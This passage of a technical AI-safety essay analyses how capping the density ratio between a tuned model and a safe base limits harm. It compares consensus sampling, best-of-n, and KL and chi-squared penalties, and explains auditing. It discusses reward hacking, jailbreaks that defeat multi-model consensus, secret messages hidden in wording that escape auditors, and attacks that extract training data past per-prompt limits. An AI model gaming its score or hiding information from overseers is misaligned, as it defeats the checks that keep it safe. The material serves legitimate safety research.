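With only 30 trials, the true rate of images with hidden messages could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third gave all its probability to its own image. For this setup, the formula predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fits the results reasonably well. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check, and it shows that the mechanism works on a real model's probabilities, but it provides little evidence about separately trained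 models.

Such models may overlap very little, especially on long texts. Kalai and colleagues suggest having larger models check the output of a small trusted model, which then serves as the base. If one in a thousand of its drafts passes the check, the density ratio is 1,000. They also consider multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which raises the limit on harm from R to 2^L · R. With R = 10 and L = 3, the limit rises from 10 to 80.

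For each attempt, consensus sampling needs one draft and every model's probability for that draft. It protects well against a flaw that someone has planted in a minority of the models, but much less against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. With s = 1, any single model can also force the system to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others write.

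### What happens when the system must always answer

Abstention frustrates users, so Reliable Consensus Sampling, a method from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), returns the best rejected draft instead. It runs the same loop, but after R rejections it takes the drafts that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. It scores each draft by its combined probability under all the models except the s that assign that draft the lowest probability, and returns the draft with the highest score.

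This adds a term to the limit on the probability of an unsafe text:

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the probability that a text chosen in the final step is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks to zero as R grows. But if Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the system reaches the final step 99% of the time, and nothing in the argument keeps ρ small. The result is no longer a limit on the density ratio.

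The experiments used probabilities from three Qwen models for the safe models and altered versions of them for the unsafe ones. The "safe rate" measured how often the final text came from a safe model, not whether the text was harmful. When unsafe models were in the minority, the safe rate was 82.9% for the new method and 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling, which abstained 71.8% of the time. If the safe rate counts abstentions as failures, as these numbers suggest, the new method returned text from unsafe models in 17.1% of runs and ordinary consensus sampling did so in 7.8%. When the unsafe models colluded, these rates were 32.1% and 15.6%. The new method abstains far less but appears to return text from unsafe models about twice as often, so abstaining is better for an operator who wants the harm bound.

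### Choosing the cap from measured harm

All of these methods leave the operator to choose a number such as n, k or R. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose it from data. Their system starts with a safe model and a tuned one, and gives each text a probability proportional to

min{t(y), β · m(y)}.

The smoother filter of Vyas and colleagues, with 2^k = β, can sample from this distribution. Rescaling divides the minimums by their sum, ψ, so the density ratio is at most β/ψ. With β = 2 and ψ = 0.4, this bound is 5, so β shouldn't be reported as the multiple.

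To choose β, the operator collects texts from the safe model and records the harm of each on a scale with a known maximum. For any β, the operator estimates the harm of the capped model by importance sampling, weighting each text by the ratio of its density under the capped model to its density under the safe model. The estimate also includes one imaginary text with the largest possible weight and the maximum harm, to allow for what the sample missed. The operator starts with a very small β, raises it in steps, and keeps the last value before the estimate exceeds the tolerated level of harm, α.

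Estimating the harm from a sample can permit a much larger ratio than the harm bound does, because the bound assumes that all the harm comes from the text with the largest ratio. If the tuned model rarely favours the harmful texts in the sample, the estimate will stay low even for a large β.

Ruling out rare harms still takes many samples. Suppose that none of 1,000 sampled texts is harmful, the maximum harm is 1 and the largest weight is 10. The weights average about 1, so the imaginary text alone contributes 10/1,010, or about 1%. Lowering this to one in a million would take about ten million samples.

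Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm exceeds α by at most an amount that depends on how much β would change if one sampled text were replaced. The guarantee holds only on average over contexts, so with a tolerance of 1%, the system could do the maximum harm in one context out of a hundred and none in the others. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

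Two of the main experiments tested the cap on the ratio. In one, a system choosing which data to learn from kept violations of a constraint near the chosen level of 20%. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters searched for good sequences of 32 tokens. Without a cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon broke the rules of the task. A cap that tolerated violations in somewhat more than 60% of sequences gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. A third experiment, on medical answers, removed doubtful claims from finished text without capping the ratio. These experiments don't show that the method can hold harmful text to very low rates.

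### Auditing a sampler

An auditor of a method that filters drafts should ask for a log of the full context, every draft with its probability under each model, and the decision to return or reject it. The auditor needs the rejected drafts because the returned texts alone aren't enough to work out ν. The auditor should also recompute some of the probabilities from the models themselves. When models divide text into tokens differently, the same text can arise from several token sequences, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Counting only one sequence makes the ratio look too high if done for the base, which is a safe error, but too low if done for the output.

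Best-of-n has no simple output probability to log. An auditor can estimate F by drawing more texts from the base and finding the fraction that score lower than the output, but it is usually easier to check the code to confirm that the system makes exactly n independent draws and returns one of them unchanged.

Steps before or after the sampler can break the limit. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest. If this removes 5% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, every remaining text becomes about 28,500 (0.95⁻²⁰⁰) times as likely. The operator can apply the same setting to the base, but then has to measure the harm and errors of the altered base. A safety filter that blocks 20% of texts and shows nothing in their place doesn't raise any ratio. If it draws a replacement instead, the other texts become 1.25 times as likely. If a later step rewrites the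 text, such as automatic translation, the auditor has to compare the rewritten text with a base that has gone through the same step.

The ratio also depends on the source of the random numbers. The hidden messages in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues depend on a secret key. Averaged over all keys, the text has the same probabilities as ordinary text, so an auditor without the key would compute a ratio of 1, even though the ratio given the key is enormous. As with the office archive, only the ratio that accounts for the hidden information is valid.

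An auditor can test the sampler by replacing the base with an artificial one that has a thousand replies, each with probability 0.001, and running the sampler a million times. With a limit of 10, no reply should have a probability above 1%, so none should appear much more than 10,000 times. Chance typically moves a count that size by about 100, so a count of 10,500 would be strong evidence of a fault. The auditor should repeat the test with several different scores, including one that strongly favours a single reply.

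In real use, one text with a ratio clearly above the limit refutes the claim, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct. A clean log doesn't prove it, because the texts that break the limit may not have come up yet. By the rule of three, if none of N independently sampled outputs exceeds the limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/N of outputs do, on average over the contexts sampled. If no text does more than h_max units of harm, this supports a weaker bound:

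E_q[h] ≤ A · E_m[h] + (3/N) · h_max.

With a million clean outputs and a maximum harm of 100 per text, the extra term is 0.0003. If the maximum harm were a million, the term would be 3, and the auditor would have to rely on the code rather than the log.

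## Why a penalty on average divergence is weaker

Developers have usually kept a tuned model near its base by penalising KL divergence during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune a model on people's preferences, the developer trains the model to maximise

(average proxy score) − β · (KL divergence from the base),

where a larger β makes divergence more costly. The KL divergence is the average of log₂ [q(y)/p(y)] over the model's own outputs, with p standing for the base. A text that is 1,024 times as likely as under the base adds 10 to the average each time the model writes it. A text that is a billion times as likely adds only 30. A modest average is therefore compatible with some enormous ratios, and the harm bound depends on the largest one.

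### One rare event under three limits

Suppose the texts of some dangerous kind, E, have a combined probability, p(E), of one in a billion under the base. If the density ratio never exceeds 1,024 (2¹⁰), the harm bound caps the system's probability of writing one of them, q(E), at 1,024 · p(E), or about one in a million.

A chi-squared limit caps the average density ratio over the system's outputs, which equals 1 + χ². The outputs in E have an average ratio of at least q(E)/p(E), and they are a share q(E) of all outputs, so they contribute at least q(E)²/p(E) to the overall average. That contribution can't exceed 1 + χ², so

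q(E) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · p(E)).

If the average ratio is at most 1,024, this gives about one in 1,000.

For KL divergence, the cheapest way to reach a given q(E) is to raise every text in E by one factor and lower everything else by another. So

KL ≥ q(E) · log₂ [q(E)/p(E)] + (1 − q(E)) · log₂ [(1 − q(E))/(1 − p(E))].

The parts of this expression that involve only q(E) add up to at least −1 bit, because a yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of entropy. Replacing them with −1 and dropping a small positive term leaves KL ≥ q(E) · log₂ [1/p(E)] − 1, or

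q(E) ≤ (KL + 1) / log₂ [1/p(E)].

With a limit of 10 bits, that is 11/29.9, or about 37%.

| Limit | Cap on q(E) if p(E) is one in a billion | Cap on q(E) if p(E) is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio 1,024 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 + χ² = 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 31,000 |
| KL divergence 10 bits | about 37% | about 28% |

A system can nearly reach the 37%. If it writes texts from E 36.6% of the time and otherwise writes as the base does, its KL divergence is 10 bits. The last column shows that making the base a thousand times safer barely improves the KL bound.

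Two systems with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in safety. Best-of-10, whose ratio never exceeds 10, has a divergence of about 2 bits and produces E at most once in a hundred million replies. Another system with the same divergence could produce E in 8% of its replies. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million by limiting KL divergence alone, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.00001 bits, which would rule out almost any useful tuning.

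The chi-squared limit also bounds expected harm, but through the square of the harm:

E_q[h] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_p[h²]).

Suppose, as before, that one human reply in a thousand does 100 units of harm, so that the average squared harm is 10. Capping the average ratio at 10 then limits expected harm to 10 units, while capping the largest ratio at 10 limits it to 1. To use the cap on the average, the auditor also has to measure the average squared harm of human writing, which depends even more on rare, severely harmful texts than the average harm does.

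### When the score has rare, enormous errors

A small KL divergence may not even prevent a system from exploiting its proxy score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

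Suppose the score's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base, so an error above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A system that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average score, but its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.0004 bits. It is no more useful than the base, since it behaves like the base 99,999 times out of 100,000 and otherwise returns texts whose scores are far too high. The harm depends on what those texts contain, and they are now 10¹³ times as likely as before. A cap of C on the density ratio rules this out, because the average of a non-negative error, like average harm, can then grow at most C-fold.

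The results are more favourable to KL when errors are light-tailed, because a small divergence then can't change the average error much. If the error is also independent of true usefulness, which has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the system as useful as one likes. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. In one of the paper's counterexamples, usefulness follows a bell curve and the score makes errors only on mediocre replies. A system that selects for ever higher scores ends up returning only those replies.

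Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of replies would add about 0.02 to the average score and 13 nats (19 bits) to the average divergence from the chat model, because the chat model would almost never write that sequence.

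So a KL penalty discourages a single absurd text. With a limit of 10 bits, a system could return that sequence only about 0.5% of the time. The penalty is much weaker against a flaw that many different texts share, because their combined probability under the base can be far higher. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails. A developer can avoid the theorem's problem by capping the score, but the 37% in the table holds for any score.

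### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so a text that is a billion times as likely as under the base adds a billion to the average instead of 30. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to limit how much true value a system can lose. Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and true value over the base's outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations of the base. Then

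true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the system needed χ² = 9 for the same proxy gain, the formula would allow a true loss of 1. The guarantee concerns average value, so it offers little protection against rare disasters, and the sample of rated texts used to estimate r would probably miss them.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training penalty whose weight rises as the correlation falls, and tested it on five tasks. In the language-model task, a small reward model supplied the proxy score and a larger one stood in for true value. With the best setting of each penalty, the median true score over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the base and 9.16 with no penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the 0.13 gap between them was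 smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework.

Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in a small grid world (9.17 against 6.86) when the penalty covered the situations the agent reached as well as its choices. In a simulation of insulin dosing, covering the situations reached mattered far more than the type of divergence. For a chatbot that answers once, penalizing choices alone is the same as penalizing both, so these results are little help in choosing a divergence there.

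If scores range from 0 to R, the ideal model under a KL penalty of strength β gives each text a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(score/β), where p(y) is the text's probability under the reference model. The ratio between the two probabilities can approach e^(R/β). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a chi-squared penalty reduces the largest ratio to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that reduces it from about 22,000 to about 11. When the range of scores is known, adding a chi-squared penalty therefore caps the ratio, provided that training finds the ideal model.

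In one of the paper's examples, a good, ordinary reply has a probability of one half under the base model and a value of 0.5. Two rare replies have a probability of 1 in 2,000 each, and one has a value of 1 and the other 0. All other replies have a value of 0. If a reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of replies, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears among them, and the reward model may then score the worthless one as if it were the excellent one. If it does, the ideal model under a KL penalty with β = 0.072 returns the rare worthless reply almost half the time. With the combined penalty and the same β, it does so about 0.4% of the time.

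An operator can also apply a chi-squared penalty without any training. The method of Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, works as follows:

1. Draw N texts from the base and use their scores to estimate a cut-off.
2. Draw more texts, and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. A text below the cut-off is never accepted.
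3. Return the first accepted text. If none of N texts is accepted, return one more ordinary draw.

With best-of-n, the ratio grows with n. Here it stays near or below 1 + R/β however many drafts the operator generates, apart from errors in the estimated cut-off. Doing the same for a KL penalty could take on the order of e^(R/β) drafts, or 22,000 in the example above.

The researchers compared this method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 made a small Phi-3 model 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics than with no selection, while the new method made it 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the other differences were also not statistically significant, and the researchers picked the best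 β for their method but didn't tune n for best-of-n. The results support chi-squared as protection against a poor score, but the researchers didn't compare it with KL.

Papers define chi-squared divergence differently, so it helps to check the definition before interpreting a figure. Both papers by Huang and colleagues define it as half the quantity used here, so a reported value of 100 means an average ratio of 201 under their definition and 101 under the one above.

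### What a KL limit does well

KL divergence is much easier to measure and train on. The divergence over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, which a developer can compute from the two models' probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is easy to optimise and seems to work well for language models. But it needs a sensible base. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found that, in simulated robot control, the penalty destabilised training when the learned base was overconfident in unfamiliar situations (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022).

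Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate from samples because rare outputs can account for nearly all of it. Suppose a system writes texts from E once in 1,000 replies, a million times as often as the base, and otherwise matches the base. Its average ratio is about 1,000, but a sample of 100 replies has a 90% chance of containing no text from E, which would give an estimate of about 1. The KL divergence of the same system is only about 0.02 bits. A developer could measure the KL divergence accurately and still have no reason to suspect that the dangerous texts had become so much more likely.

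When the log-ratio is nearly the same for all outputs, however, a KL limit is almost as good as a cap on the ratio. Vyas and colleagues prove this for a system with a KL divergence of at most k bits. If the log-ratio lies within a fraction ε of its average for all but a share δ of the outputs, then

q(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · p(E) + δ.

The proof splits the outputs in E into two groups. The usual ratio bound applies to those with a log-ratio of at most (1 + ε)k, and the others have a total probability of at most δ. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the bound for the billion-to-one event is about 3 in a million, compared with 37% from the KL limit alone.

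The system that writes dangerous texts 36.6% of the time fails this condition badly. Its log-ratio is 28.4 bits for those texts and −0.7 for everything else, so no output is near the average of 10. A sample of ten replies in that context would almost certainly reveal the problem. Confirming that δ is very small takes far more samples. By the rule of three, showing that δ is below one in a million takes about three million outputs without an exception. With 3,000 outputs, δ could still be 0.001, which makes the bound no better than the chi-squared one.

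### What follows for deployed models

In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues called the KL penalty the industry standard for RLHF. But experiments in 2025 with a pessimistic reward model got better results without the penalty, so an auditor can't assume that a newer model was trained with it. If a developer drops the penalty, nothing in the training objective limits even the average log-ratio. The model may still end up close to its base, but an auditor would have to measure the divergence to know.

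A developer who kept the penalty still can't work out the ratio from it. The weight β sets how heavily divergence is penalized but doesn't cap it, so training can increase the divergence wherever the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, but the target is an average over prompts as well as outputs. A divergence of 1,000 bits on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 10 bits. Users may also send prompts unlike those in training.

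The penalty in RLHF also usually measures divergence from a model that the developer has already tuned on example answers, so it doesn't include how far that model has moved from human writing. Caps on the ratio multiply along such a chain of models, as they did for the learned base, but average divergences don't combine this way.

Saying "we trained with a KL penalty" or "the divergence is 10 bits" doesn't establish any value of C. To support a claim about a ratio, the developer has to enforce the cap when the system generates text, for instance by filtering the tuned model's drafts as Vyas and colleagues do. KL training still helps, because the filter rejects few drafts from a model whose log-ratio rarely exceeds the threshold.

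## Setting the multiple for long texts, conversations and many users

An operator who can enforce a cap on the density ratio still has to decide how high to set it. Let t be the most expected harm per reply that the operator will tolerate, and let b be the baseline harm. The bound, C · b, stays within t as long as

C ≤ t / b.

If people write a dangerous reply one time in a million (b) and the operator tolerates one in 100,000 (t), C can be as high as 10. If t is smaller than b, no multiple is small enough, because C can't be less than 1. The operator then needs a safer baseline or should have the system refuse. The bound no longer limits harm once C · b reaches the worst harm a reply could do. If harm is measured as a probability, this happens at C = 1/b.

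Most operators will only be able to estimate an upper limit on b from a sample of human replies. If none of n replies is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n, so C can be at most t · n/3. With 300,000 harmless replies and a tolerance of one in 10,000, C can be at most 10. If the operator enforces the cap against a learned base that may overestimate human probabilities by a factor of B, the multiple can be at most t/(b · B).

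Each kind of harm has its own budget, and the smallest one sets C. If people write insults in 1% of replies and the operator tolerates 2%, C is 2, even if the budget for dangerous advice would allow a C of 10. It may be better to filter out insults separately, without drawing replacements.

Probability ratios multiply along a text, so the budget is easier to count in bits, as log₂ C. If human writing causes harm one time in a million, the budget can reach about 20 bits before the bound becomes vacuous. A baseline ten times lower adds only 3.3 bits. An ordinary reply of 200 tokens, at 2 bits per token, carries 400 bits.

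### How small differences multiply with length

If each token is allowed to be 1.01 times as likely as under the base, a text of 1,000 tokens can be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. To keep a whole text within C = 10, the limit per token would have to be 1.12 for 20 tokens, 1.012 for 200 and 1.0023 for 1,000. Limiting the whole text is better because the system can then raise the probability of the few tokens that matter by more. Best-of-n limits the ratio for the whole text to n, whatever its length.

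The figure of 21,000 is a worst case that may almost never occur. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely options, and the AI picks a particular one 50.5% of the time. Only a text containing nothing but the favoured options reaches 21,000. In most texts, the tokens the AI makes more likely and those it makes less likely nearly cancel out, and fewer than one output in a million has a ratio above 5. The probability of any kind of harmful text is then at most one in a million plus five times its human probability. This bound is good for common harms but useless for harms that people cause once in a billion replies.

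A system that always gives the same answer still needs a very large multiple. For an answer of 200 tokens at 2 bits each, C must be 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Choosing at random among a million such answers would only reduce this to about 2³⁸⁰. *When to use quantilization* warns that alternating between imitation and optimisation during training can also make a system settle on one fixed action. In a chatbot, stored answers, standard disclaimers and always picking the most likely token have the same effect.

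A tight limit forces the AI to keep nearly all the variety of human wording. If every text carries 400 bits, an AI with C = 1,024 must spread its output over at least 2³⁹⁰ different texts, so it loses at most 10 of the 400 bits.

### Lowering the temperature

Many operators lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. At temperature 0.5, the system squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, squaring gives 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling gives about 0.988 and 0.012. The first token is then 1.098 times as likely as before. Over 200 such choices, the ratio can reach about 1.2 × 10⁸.

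Ratios this high are typical, because the lower temperature favors the likelier token at every choice. The text that takes the likelier token every time has the highest ratio, and it makes up 8.6% of the output. The average log-ratio is about 19 bits, so a typical output has a ratio of more than half a million. The shift is even larger when the two tokens are closer in probability. At 0.7 to 0.3, the likelier token's probability rises by a factor of 1.21.

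A temperature of 0.95 gives a ratio of about 9 over 200 choices between options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 59,000 over 1,000 such choices. The operator can apply the same temperature to the base and measure the base again with that setting, as with dropping unlikely tokens.

### Why models overlap less on long texts

Methods that rely on agreement between models also work less well on long texts. Suppose two models choose between the same two options at every token, one with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Their overlap is 80% on one token, 37% on 20 tokens, 0.4% on 200 and less than one in a billion on 1,000. The small differences at each token add up, so it is almost always possible to tell which model wrote a long text.

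Kalai and colleagues bound the probability of harm for an idealised system that gives each text a probability proportional to the median of the models' probabilities. If most of the models are safe, the system's probability of harm is at most the safe models' combined probability of harm divided by their overlap, so a small overlap weakens the bound. If two of three models are safe and resemble the pair above, dividing by their overlap multiplies the bound by 2.7 for 20 tokens and by about 230 for 200.

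### Measuring a tuned model's ratio

To measure how far tuning has moved a model, an auditor draws texts from the tuned model, computes each text's probability under both the tuned and original models, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The auditor should report totals for whole texts, including the highest totals, and each text's length, because small differences per token add up. An average of 0.1 bits per token comes to 20 bits over 200 tokens, a ratio of about a million, and 100 bits over 1,000 tokens.

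Even untuned models can differ by more than this. For the two pairs of language models that Vyas and colleagues combined, the average upper limits per token add up to 102 and 46 bits over 200 tokens. Typical ratios may well be lower, but the models in each pair shared a design and data source. Tuning changes a model on purpose, so an operator shouldn't expect a tuned model's long replies to stay within 20 bits without a filter.

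A low rate per token gives little assurance of safety either. The teacher that learned to answer with silence had 20 nats for 256 tokens, or about 0.11 bits per token.

### Comparing meanings

Most of the bits in a reply come from its wording, which often makes no difference to the reader. If 40% of pharmacists would tell a customer not to combine two drugs, an AI that always says so is only 2.5 times as likely to give that advice. The ratio for the exact text of its reply could be 2⁴⁰⁰. This suggests capping the ratio for a reply's meaning.

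Sort all texts into groups so that each group M contains the wordings of one meaning. Let Q(M) and P(M) be the total probabilities that the AI and people give to the group. If Q(M) ≤ C · P(M) for every group, and all texts in a group do the same harm, h(M), then

E_q[h] = Σ Q(M) h(M) ≤ Σ C · P(M) h(M) = C · E_p[h].

This is the original proof with groups in place of texts. Grouping never raises the multiple, because if every text in a group has a ratio of at most C, so does the group. Larger groups allow a smaller multiple but need a stronger assumption. If every possible text were in one group, C would be 1 for any system, but we would have to assume that all texts are equally harmful. An operator should therefore choose the grouping rule before measuring any ratio.

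The assumption that all wordings of a meaning do equal harm needn't hold exactly. If the worst wording of any meaning does at most V times the average harm of people's wordings of it, the AI's expected harm is at most C · V times the baseline, E_p[h]. If the worst wording adds at most d units of harm to that average, the bound is C · E_p[h] + d. With C = 2.5, a baseline of 0.1 and d = 0.05, this second bound is 0.3.

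We need the assumption only when the AI chooses the wording as well as the meaning. If the AI chooses only the meaning and then words it exactly as people would, each text's ratio equals its group's ratio.

### Whether all wordings do equal harm

The assumption is false for some harms, such as copyright infringement. Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its ideas. Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) gives the example of a cookbook, whose text may be protected while the cooking methods are not. A close copy of a recipe and a fresh description of the same dish mean the same thing, but only the copy infringes.

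Hidden content is a worse problem because no reader can check for it. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary-looking text can carry a secret message, and long code can contain a security flaw, in ways that provably escape inspection. A judge that groups texts by meaning would put such a text with harmless texts that say the same thing. A cap on exact texts limits how much can be hidden. With consensus sampling, one reply can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 4 bits for R = 15. But if wording alone accounts for 300 bits of a reply, an AI that can choose the wording freely has room to hide five 16-digit card numbers.

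For advice, the assumption seems more reasonable, though wording still affects whether readers notice a warning or misread a dose. An auditor can test it by showing randomly chosen readers different wordings of the same reply, all with the same author label, and recording what they understood and would do. The wordings should include the ones the AI prefers, since a system that optimises a score may pick the most persuasive or least cautious version. If 1% of readers misread one wording and 2% misread another, the auditor needs about 2,300 readers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need far more readers to show that no wording causes a rare disaster.

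The assumption looks poor when another AI system reads the text, because Angell and colleagues found that just rephrasing a request can make a harmful reply far more likely.

### Grouping replies by meaning in practice

One practical rule is to put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model can judge this, with people checking a sample. The auditor first mixes the human and AI replies so that the judge can't tell which is which. The auditor then compares each reply with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

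One weakness of the rule is that small differences can add up. A judge may call "about ten" equivalent to "a dozen", and "a dozen" equivalent to "fifteen", until the chain links two doses that a patient must not confuse. For medical text, the auditor could require all numbers, drug names and negations to match exactly.

Long replies also have more possible meanings. If a reply can include or omit each of 30 separate claims, it has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible meanings, and most of these will be missing from any sample. The auditor can group replies by only the claims that affect a particular harm, such as the dose and the warning, but then has to argue that the other 28 don't affect that harm.

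Counting the replies in each group estimates the ratio fairly well for common meanings but very poorly for rare ones. If a meaning appears in none of 1,000 human replies and in five of 1,000 AI replies, its true ratio could be about 2 or a million. As with exact texts, the guarantee has to come from how the system generates replies.

Best-of-n can also limit the probability ratio for meanings rather than exact texts. The system chooses one of n drafts from the base model, then rewrites it to improve the grammar, order and tone without changing the meaning. By the same argument as for exact texts, each meaning is at most n times as likely as under the base model. If the rewriting changes the meaning in a share f of replies, and no reply can do more than h_max units of harm, the bound on expected harm grows by at most f · h_max.

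### Many replies whose harms add up

Where the harms of separate replies simply add up, the number of users doesn't change the multiple, but it does change the rate of harm per reply that an operator can tolerate. A service that gives ten million replies a year and accepts 100 harmful ones can tolerate one in 100,000. If it wants the chance of a disaster during the year to be at most 1%, it needs C · b to be at most one in a billion.

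One user who asks repeatedly can raise the total risk as much as many users can. If C · b is one in 10,000, someone who asks the same question a thousand times has up to a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply. For requests where one harmful reply is enough to do the damage, the operator should set the tolerance per user.

Adding up harms within a conversation takes more care, because the AI's earlier replies are part of the context for its later ones. The harm of the fifth reply is at most C times the harm a person's reply would do at that point in the same conversation. But the AI may have led the user into a situation that is rare in human conversations, such as an angry argument, where human replies are also more harmful. An auditor who measured the baseline b on ordinary conversations would then understate the cap. The auditor needs to measure b on replies from people who take over conversations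 that the AI began.

### Harms that depend on a whole conversation

Harm can build up over several replies. A user may dismiss one doubtful agreement with a delusion but be convinced by ten in a row. The harm then comes from the whole transcript, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of every reply and every user message. If users react to a given transcript in the same way whether a model or a human is replying, the probabilities of their messages cancel in the ratio, and a limit of C per reply allows a ratio of up to Cᵐ over m replies. With C = 2 and twenty replies, that is about a million.

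If a person agrees with the delusion in 10% of replies, independently each time, the probability of ten agreements in a row is one in ten billion. An AI with C = 5 can agree in 50% of replies, which raises the probability of ten in a row to about one in a thousand. The harmful conversation is then almost ten million times as likely, even though every reply is within the limit.

The comparison is less bleak for real replies because they aren't independent. Somebody who has agreed once will probably agree again. If the human probability of agreeing is 10% for the first reply and 90% for each later one, a person agrees ten times in a row 3.9% of the time. The AI can raise the first probability to 50% and the others to 100%, so the ratio for all ten is about 13. The ratio can't exceed Cᵐ, and it comes close only when each reply is unlikely from a person even given the earlier ones.

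This is probably part of why, as MIRI reports, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Actions that are each fairly likely can form a plan that people would hardly ever follow. Her guarantee extends easily to a series of independent games whose harms add up, but a long conversation seldom meets those conditions.

One option is to quantilize whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to write after every possible transcript. Suppose the system chose a single policy at the start, picking each one with at most C times the probability that people would follow it, and then kept to it. The ratio for the whole conversation would then be at most C. Ranking the policies is difficult, however, because their scores depend on what the user will say.

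Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a version called quantilal control for a system that moves among a finite number of states. The harm is a sum of unknown penalties, one for each state the system passes through, with earlier moments possibly counting for more. What matters then is how often the system visits each state compared with the base policy. The best guaranteed value is the highest achievable value of

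(average score) − η · (largest ratio of visits to any state),

where η is the most that the penalties can cost the base policy on average. If people spend 1% of their time in the worst state and the largest ratio is 5, the system spends at most 5% there. A conversation could go on for a thousand turns without raising this ratio to a thousandth power, because the penalty depends on the current state and never on the path to it. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

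For a chatbot, though, the states would have to include facts such as whether the user is distressed, and the calculation needs the probability of moving from each state to the next. Those probabilities are a model of how readers react, which the comparison with human writing was supposed to make unnecessary. Quantilal control seems better suited to machines in well-understood surroundings.

A cruder method needs no model of users. The system keeps a running product of the ratios of its replies and limits the ratio of each new reply to C divided by that product. With best-of-n and C = 8, it can choose between two drafts for three of its replies, and must send plain draws from the base for the rest. The system has to keep the running product for as long as the harm can build up, so if it remembers a user between sessions, starting a new chat shouldn't reset the product.

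### Prompts that are safe one at a time

The clearest proof that a limit on each prompt can fail over several prompts comes from work on copyright. The near access-free models of Vyas and colleagues give any output at most 2ᵏ times the probability that a safe model gives it. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some models meet this limit on every prompt and still let a user recover the entire training data word for word, with a probability above 99%. The safe model in the proof produces pure noise. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

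For example, a model might answer every prompt with a single 0 or 1, where a safe model would toss a fair coin. On the prompt "17", the model gives the seventeenth bit of a stored novel with probability 0.536 and the opposite bit otherwise. The ratio never exceeds 1.072, or 0.1 bits. But a user who repeats the prompt 10,000 times and takes the more common answer will almost certainly have the right bit, and can then get the next bit the same way.

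A second construction needs only one prompt. It targets the method that rescales the minimum of two models' probabilities, for which the multiple varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose only one of the two models was trained on a certain poem, and the user describes the poem's ideas without using any of its words. That model always returns the poem, while the other gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Every other text has probability zero under the first model, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to 1. The method's formula gives a ratio of up to 10¹⁰⁰ for that prompt, which reveals the danger, but an operator who quotes the average over ordinary prompts would miss it.

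These models were designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may provide useful protection in many natural settings. He also describes Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's VA3 attack, which reliably got image models to produce outputs that infringe on a chosen work. The attack is good evidence that the filter can fail in practice, though the version they attacked differed from the original.

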